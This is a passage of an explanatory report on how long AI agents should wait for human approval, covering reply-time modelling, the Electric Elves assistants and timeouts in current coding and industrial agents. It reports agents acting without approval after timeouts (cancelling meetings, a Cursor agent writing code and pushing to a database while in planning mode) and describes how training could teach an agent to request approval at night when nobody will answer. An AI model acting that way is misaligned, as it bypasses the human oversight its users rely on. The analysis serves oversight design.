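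The times to a decision leave out pull requests that were still open, so they have the same bias as the email data. The latest decision in AIDev came less than four hours after the last pull request was opened, so people had little time to decide on the newest ones. Russo had followed pull requests written by people for almost a year longer. When he applied the same end date to them, 8.1% of the decided ones counted as still open. He did not fit a survival model, and Dao and colleagues leave one for future work.

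### Closures that are not replies

Some pull requests close because nobody replied. In the study by Qi and colleagues, Devin closed 37 performance fixes for inactivity after they had been open for a median of 209.8 hours, and 26 of them contained no text from a person. GitHub projects can also close inactive pull requests with a "stale bot", and *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (2026) describes one that labels a pull request after 60 days of inactivity and closes it a week later.

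An agent that counts such closures as human replies will overestimate how many requests get a reply. Suppose 20 of the shop's 100 requests are still open after a week and the agent closes them all. The log would then show 20 replies at once, and the estimated survival function would fall to zero. A new agent trained on this log would predict that every request gets a reply by the end of the week.

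If the chance of a fault were 0.2 and each hour of waiting subtracted only 0.1, waiting a week for a guaranteed reply would be worth about 6.8, compared with zero for dropping the fix. The new agent would therefore wait all week for a reply that would never come. The log should treat these requests as censored when the agent closes them. It would then give no information about replies after a week, because the agent never waited longer.

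Automatic closing for inactivity may have a large effect on Devin's record. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, examined 8,106 proposed bug fixes. Only 3% of Devin's were still open, compared with 21.8% of Copilot's. But a sample of fixes closed without being merged included 50 of Devin's, and 27 of those had closed automatically for inactivity. If that sample is representative, about 29% of all Devin's fixes ended this way.

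Other pull requests close because the opportunity has lapsed. Of the 326 unmerged fixes in Alam and colleagues' full sample, 72 closed because another pull request had already solved the problem. In the shop's model, such cases belong in the discount rate r. Counting them as replies would raise the estimated hazard and make waiting look better, even though they are a reason to wait less.

### Slow reviewers and long waits

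The hazard in a combined log may fall only because some people reply more slowly than others, even if each person's reply rate is constant. Reply times in the data do differ widely between people. In the Yahoo study, teenagers had a median reply time of 13 minutes, and older users took longer. In *Probing human response times*, Johansen found that replies in the university email records followed a density of roughly 1/(t + c), where c is about a quarter of an hour, but left open whether individuals also follow this pattern.

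Russo found that about two-fifths of the variation in the logarithm of the time to decide on a pull request lay between projects, after allowing for the agent, the size of the change and other known features. For waits of several hours, a project one standard deviation slower than average took about 2.8 times as long to decide on an agent's pull request.

Suppose replies are memoryless within each project and take 10 hours on average in a typical one. The average is then about 28 hours in a project one standard deviation slower and under 4 hours in a project one standard deviation faster. With the shop's payoffs, the agent should release the fix at once in the slow project and wait indefinitely in the other two. If it combined all three logs, it would see a falling hazard and might use one finite timeout everywhere.

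Differences between people can't be the whole explanation, because Barabási found the same pattern in one person's replies. But the requests one person receives also differ in importance. In a version of his model that he uses to derive the power law, a task of a given priority has the same chance of being chosen at every step, so its wait is memoryless. The hazard falls only because the less important tasks are the ones still waiting. In this model, an agent that knew how important its request was to the engineer would have no reason to stop partway through the wait. An agent that doesn't know can infer from a long silence that she probably considers the request unimportant.

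To separate these explanations, the shop would need a log of who received each request and how urgent it was. If the hazard still falls among requests of the same urgency to the same engineer, the cause may be something that changes during the wait. This comparison needs many requests to each engineer.

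## How have timeouts worked in deployed agents?

In 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California gave its members software assistants through a system called Electric Elves. The assistants often had to decide how long to wait for a reply, and Scerri and colleagues developed their theory of timeouts for this system. Each assistant could reschedule its user's meetings, order lunch and volunteer the user for research presentations. It asked questions through a workstation dialog box, a Palm handheld or a mobile phone.

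The most frequent and difficult decision was whether the user would be on time for a meeting. The user usually knew the answer but didn't always reply, while everyone else might be waiting in the meeting room.

In the first version, each assistant used its user's earlier answers to learn rules for choosing an action and rules for deciding whether to ask before taking it. An assistant that asked would wait indefinitely for a reply, so colleagues wasted time at meetings waiting for news that never came.

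The researchers then added a five-minute timeout, after which the assistant decided for itself. Performance improved, but the assistants made some serious mistakes once they ran around the clock. After one timeout, an assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting, and after another, an assistant volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give. Two more failures had little to do with the timeout. One assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from past examples, and another postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

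Five minutes was a reasonable wait for some replies but far too short for others. Scerri and colleagues estimate that users took five minutes on average to answer at a workstation, an hour on a Palm, and two days to decide whether to give a presentation. If replies are memoryless, as their model assumes, 63% of the workstation replies arrive within five minutes, compared with 8% of the Palm replies and 0.2% of the replies about presentations.

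The timeout also didn't depend on what would happen when it ran out. In the model, acting after five minutes works well if the assistant's decision is about as good as the user's, but very badly if the user's decision is worth ten times as much.

### Paying to postpone the deadline

Unlike the shop's agent, the replacement could give the user more time to reply. For example, an assistant could postpone a meeting by 15 minutes. This inconvenienced the other participants, but it also saved them from waiting in the meeting room.

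The shop's agent would face the same choice if its fix were for a sale in 24 hours and it could pay to postpone the sale by a day. Suppose the engineer takes 10 hours on average to reply and has not replied by the deadline. Releasing the fix immediately is worth 40, while waiting another day and then releasing it is worth 61.9, so the agent should pay up to 21.9 to postpone the sale. If she takes 30 hours on average, waiting another day is worth only 29.1, and the agent should not postpone the sale even if postponing is free.

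The option to postpone is also worth almost nothing at the time of the request if the reviewer replies very quickly. If the engineer takes an average of one hour to reply, postponing would be worth up to 47.1 at the deadline, but the chance that she still hasn't replied by then is less than one in a billion. Scerri and colleagues find the same pattern in their model, where postponing helps most when the chance of a reply is neither very low nor very high.

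The new assistants used a Markov decision process to choose among asking, waiting, postponing and deciding alone. This model lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next situation. An algorithm uses it to find the action with the highest expected payoff in every situation. The model for each meeting had 2,800 situations, which differed in the time left, the user's location, any reply so far and how often the meeting had already been moved.

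The payoffs included the value of holding the meeting and of having the user there. The model subtracted penalties for keeping people waiting, moving the meeting and interrupting the user, with a larger penalty for a phone message than for a dialog box. It allowed at most three postponements. In one plan, the assistant asks its user, waits, and then postpones the meeting by 15 minutes if it still has no answer.

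A single timeout would not have been enough here, because an assistant could detect changes in its user's location while it waited. A user became much more likely to reply once she returned to her office, and was unlikely to attend a meeting on time if she was still off site just before it.

The assistants planned to ask most often when postponing would do moderate harm. They didn't need to ask when it would do little harm, because they could just postpone, or when it would do great harm, because they could rule it out.

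### Seven months of use

Ten people used the new version heavily between June and December 2000, and their assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings moved or did not take place, and the assistants usually made at least half of these changes on their own.

Scerri and colleagues also used their simpler mathematical model to calculate the value of different plans. The table shows four of their six cases, using the best timeout for each rather than a fixed five minutes.

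| Meeting and user's location | Decide at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, in the office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large meeting, away from the department | 14.6 | −200 quadrillion | 14.6 | 7.7 |

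The losses from waiting indefinitely are enormous because the harm from delay is assumed to grow exponentially. If it had grown at a constant rate, the assistant would have had no reason to take back a decision it was right to hand over, because replies are memoryless, meaning that the chance of getting one soon doesn't depend on how long the assistant has already waited. The exact figures matter less than the ranking, which fits what happened when the first assistants left people stranded.

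With a well-chosen timeout, asking is worth two to three times as much as deciding immediately in three of the four cases. Asking adds nothing for a large meeting when the user is away, because the harm from waiting grows too quickly for a slow reply to be useful.

In the model, postponing a meeting after asking adds almost no benefit and usually makes the plan worse. But the real assistants often postponed a meeting before they asked. Postponing may let the assistant soon find out where the user is going, a benefit the model leaves out because it assumes that the user stays in one place.

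Scerri and colleagues report that after the change, the assistants never repeated any of the four serious mistakes. The remaining errors were typically small, such as asking a user a few minutes earlier than necessary. Because wrongly cancelling a meeting carried a high penalty, the assistants asked before cancelling, and one long postponement now scored better than many short ones.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from comparing two versions of a system used by the people who built it. They list four failures of the old version without saying how many decisions it made, and they did not run the two versions side by side. Some users also adapted by arriving a minute or two early, in case their assistants treated them as late and postponed the meeting.

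### What today's products do after silence

Current products differ in how long they wait for a reply and in what they do after the wait. The main documents are Cognition's *Interactive Planning*, which covers the coding agent Devin; HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, which covers agents that work with industrial data; and two guides for developers who build their own agents, Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* and Agno's *Timeout*. The details about questions in Claude Code come from Tsukuboshi's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* (2026).

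| Product | Default wait | What happens without a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Devin, after proposing a plan | 30 seconds | It proceeds with the plan |
| HiveMQ, if an action needs approval | 5 minutes | The agent takes the action |
| Temporal's example | 5 minutes | The agent cancels the action |
| Agno | No limit | If the developer sets a limit, the default is to cancel |
| Claude Code, after asking a question | No limit | If the user sets a limit, it takes the option already selected |

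Users can change Devin's 30-second timeout, and Cognition recommends a "Wait for my approval" button for complex tasks. Temporal says its agent can wait for days or indefinitely without using computing power, but work that depends on the reply is still blocked.

Agno lets developers choose whether to approve, skip or cancel after a timeout. It suggests approving if the action is low-risk and delays are harmful, skipping if the step is optional, and cancelling if going ahead without review is unacceptable. This is close to the rule for the stopping payoff G, under which the agent acts alone only if A is positive.

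HiveMQ likewise recommends treating silence as a refusal for high-impact actions, such as deleting records or stopping a production line. Developers have to select this themselves because the default is to continue.

Refusing an action when nobody replies isn't always safe. In HiveMQ's production-line example, the agent requests approval to stop the line because a measurement has failed its quality checks. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the agent cancels the stop and the line keeps running. The shop's model sets the value of dropping an action at zero, but in this case it could be far below zero.

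Codex also puts a time limit on some questions. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* lists an experimental tool that asks the user one to three short questions. According to *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026), a guide published by the software company Aident, OpenAI documents an optional field that lets the program displaying a question resolve it after a set interval. Mercer reports that in Plan mode, where Codex prepares a plan before working, this can happen after 60 seconds. At the end of July 2026, users were still asking OpenAI for a setting to turn the timer off.

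### Timers that users did not expect

In Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, a timeout led the agent to start work that its user had not approved. The user, who was running a February 2026 version, reported the fault on the company's forum in *While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code*. The agent had asked some questions in a mode meant only for planning. When the questions timed out, it carried out the plan and tried to push changes to a database. A Cursor staff member replied that this was a known issue and advised answering before the timeout.

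In June, another user reported in *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* that the timer could run out while someone was typing and erase the answer. Staff said that recent builds had no such timer and would wait as long as necessary. The user then tested three cases, including one with an option selected and one with a partly typed answer. In all three, the timer ran out and the program reported to the agent that the user had skipped the questions.

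That message presents silence as a reply. A user who skips a question has seen it and left the choice to the agent, but a user who is away has done neither. If the user is partway through typing an answer, a reply is probably seconds away, so the timer ends the wait when the reply hazard is high.

Timers can also affect the quality of replies. In *askTool timeout should be disableable*, a Cursor user describes returning to the computer to find that the agent had gone ahead with default answers. The user felt rushed to read and answer even when at the computer. In the formula for h*, the value of a reply doesn't depend on the timeout, but a short timeout may make reviewers less careful.

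Claude Code briefly had a timer, on by default, that let it continue when a user didn't answer a question. Thariq, the engineer who made the change, said on the forum Hacker News that questions had been unexpectedly blocking long jobs. He apologised and said that the timer should have been optional and listed in the release notes. He had not designed the questions as a safety check, but some users had come to rely on them as one. Anthropic made the timer optional in version 2.1.200, which Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026) dates to 3 July.

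An agent that waits indefinitely for a reply can lose hours of working time. One user reported leaving an agent to work for hours and returning to find a question it had asked near the start. Even without a timer, an agent can lose less time if it has other work to do while it waits. Vaughan (2026) describes test versions of Codex that can send several questions at once and continue with independent work until the answers arrive.

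### Is 30 seconds the best timeout?

Devin's default makes sense only for certain combinations of reply times and costs. Suppose half of users are away and won't return in time to matter, while the others reply at a constant rate, after 20 seconds on average. After 30 seconds of silence, the chance that the user is there has fallen from 50% to 18%. Someone who is there replies at a rate of 3 per minute, so the hazard is

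0.18 × 3 ≈ 0.55 per minute.

A 30-second timeout is best if the reply hazard rate at 30 seconds equals h*, the rate at which waiting longer stops being worthwhile. For that to be true, the harm from a minute's delay must equal about 55% of the value a reply would add.

That is plausible if mistakes waste little work. If waiting uses up only the agent's working time, a reply would have to save about 1.8 minutes of work on average, as it would if the plan had a one in ten chance of sending the agent on an 18-minute detour. If the detour would take two hours, the best timeout is 71 seconds, and stopping after 30 seconds instead loses less than a minute of work on average.

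For the shop's fix, the loss from a minute's delay is less than 0.1% of the value a reply adds. The best timeout is then about 2 minutes 45 seconds, by which time almost everyone who is present will have answered.

If the people who are away come back and answer after an hour on average, the agent should instead wait indefinitely, because the hazard never falls below 1 per hour, about 20 times the shop's threshold. Waiting indefinitely is worth 88.6, compared with 59.6 for a 30-second timeout.

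A longer wait is also better when a smaller share of users are away. If only a tenth are away, 30 seconds is the best wait only if a minute's delay loses about twice as much value as a reply adds. Devin proposes its plan soon after the user starts a session, when the user may well still be there, though some people start a session so that they can leave.

### Computed timeouts or fixed rules?

An agent can calculate a timeout for each request, or people can set one in advance. Electric Elves provides the best evidence for calculating timeouts, because a single rule worked badly across different meetings and locations. Scerri and colleagues also generated random groups of 3 to 25 decision makers and found that the best plan handed over the decision more than once in 70% of cases. The harm from waiting rose exponentially in all of these cases, which favours taking decisions back.

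The researchers' assistants also held auctions to choose who would present at research meetings. At first, a Markov decision process determined when to close the bidding. The costs and the pattern of bids were similar each time, so this calculation was unnecessary, and the researchers replaced it with a simple rule in three lines of code. In three past auctions, the decision process had closed the bidding with 25%, 14% and 29% of the time left, and the simple rule would have closed it with 26%, 20% and 23% left.

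A timeout calculated from inaccurate inputs can be wrong. Suppose the shop's agent puts the chance of a fault at 0.05 when it is really 0.1, and the engineer takes 12 hours on average to reply. The agent calculates a threshold of 0.108 per hour and releases the fix at once. The true value of doing so is 40, compared with 58.9 for waiting for her reply.

Small errors in a planner's costs need not do much harm. When Scerri and colleagues varied the costs in their planner, small changes around the values they had chosen hardly affected its decisions. At other values, a small change sometimes altered the plan a great deal.

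Underestimating the loss from a mistake is more dangerous. Suppose the agent believes that every faulty fix causes a loss of 500, but for some fixes the true loss is 5,000. Releasing one of those without approval is worth −410, while dropping it is worth zero. A fixed rule that treats silence as a no gives up 40 on every ordinary unanswered fix, but it is still the better rule if more than about 9% of unanswered fixes are the kind that can lose 5,000.

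Someone could also cause such an error deliberately. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that text from an attacker might persuade a language model that a risky request is harmless. It therefore recommends that fixed logic make the final decision on risk, rather than a model that has read the same text. An attacker's text could distort a model's estimate of p or L in the same way.

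AWS suggests a time limit on human review, because an agent that waits forever stalls whenever its reviewer is unavailable. When the limit passes, the request goes to a second reviewer or a manager, and if that fails, the agent uses a safe fallback, usually blocking the action. AWS also advises against sending every action to a person, because reviewers then approve without looking. The low catch rates of Anthropic's testers are consistent with this.

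A timeout can also reward an agent for asking when nobody will reply. Suppose the shop's agent may release a fix after five minutes without a reply, and an engineer at her desk takes five minutes on average to answer. During the day, she answers 63% of requests in time and stops about 6% of all fixes. At three in the morning, she stops none. If training rewarded the agent for completed releases regardless of their results, the agent could learn to ask at night. Every fix would then go out, and asking for approval would only delay it by five minutes.

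The incentive reverses if silence means no. About 57% of fixes would go out during the day and none at night, so an agent trying to release them would ask when somebody was there. A timer that runs only during working hours would also remove the advantage of asking at night.

HiveMQ gives operators several options for unattended hours, including alerting someone on call, running the agent only during staffed hours, and letting the agent continue after a short timeout. It limits the last option to actions that are acceptable without approval. For those actions, an approval request adds little at night, because nobody is likely to see it before the agent acts.

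An agent can combine calculation with fixed rules. Users of Electric Elves could forbid particular actions, and the planner then looked for the best plan that obeyed those rules. Some users ruled out moving meetings to lunchtime. Others required their assistants to ask in situations where the users knew they would always answer, such as when they were in the office at the time of a meeting. Such rules let people supply facts that the agent would need many observations to learn.

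### Can language models learn how long to wait?

The clearest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues' card-game study, in which GPT-6 improved noticeably with practice only if its partner reasoned about silence. Waits in the game last seconds and feedback comes quickly, whereas a deployed agent may wait hours for a reviewer, and a mistake may be discovered much later or not at all.

According to Mercer, the model in Codex can include a time limit when it asks the user a question. Some users report that instructing it never to do so works, while others report that timers still appear. Mercer therefore recommends a small program that removes the time limit before the question reaches the user. These reports are about how well the model follows instructions and don't show whether it chooses good timeouts.

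Telling the agent when someone will be available may be easier than having it learn this itself. In a reply to Thariq, one Claude Code user reported good results from telling the model that he was going to make dinner and that it should work alone for two hours. This is only one person's experience, but such a message gives the agent information about the reply hazard that it would otherwise have to infer from silence.

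Learning from experience also requires a record of late replies, which a product can easily lose. In the Cursor fault, the question panel stayed open after the timeout, but the agent ignored any late reply.
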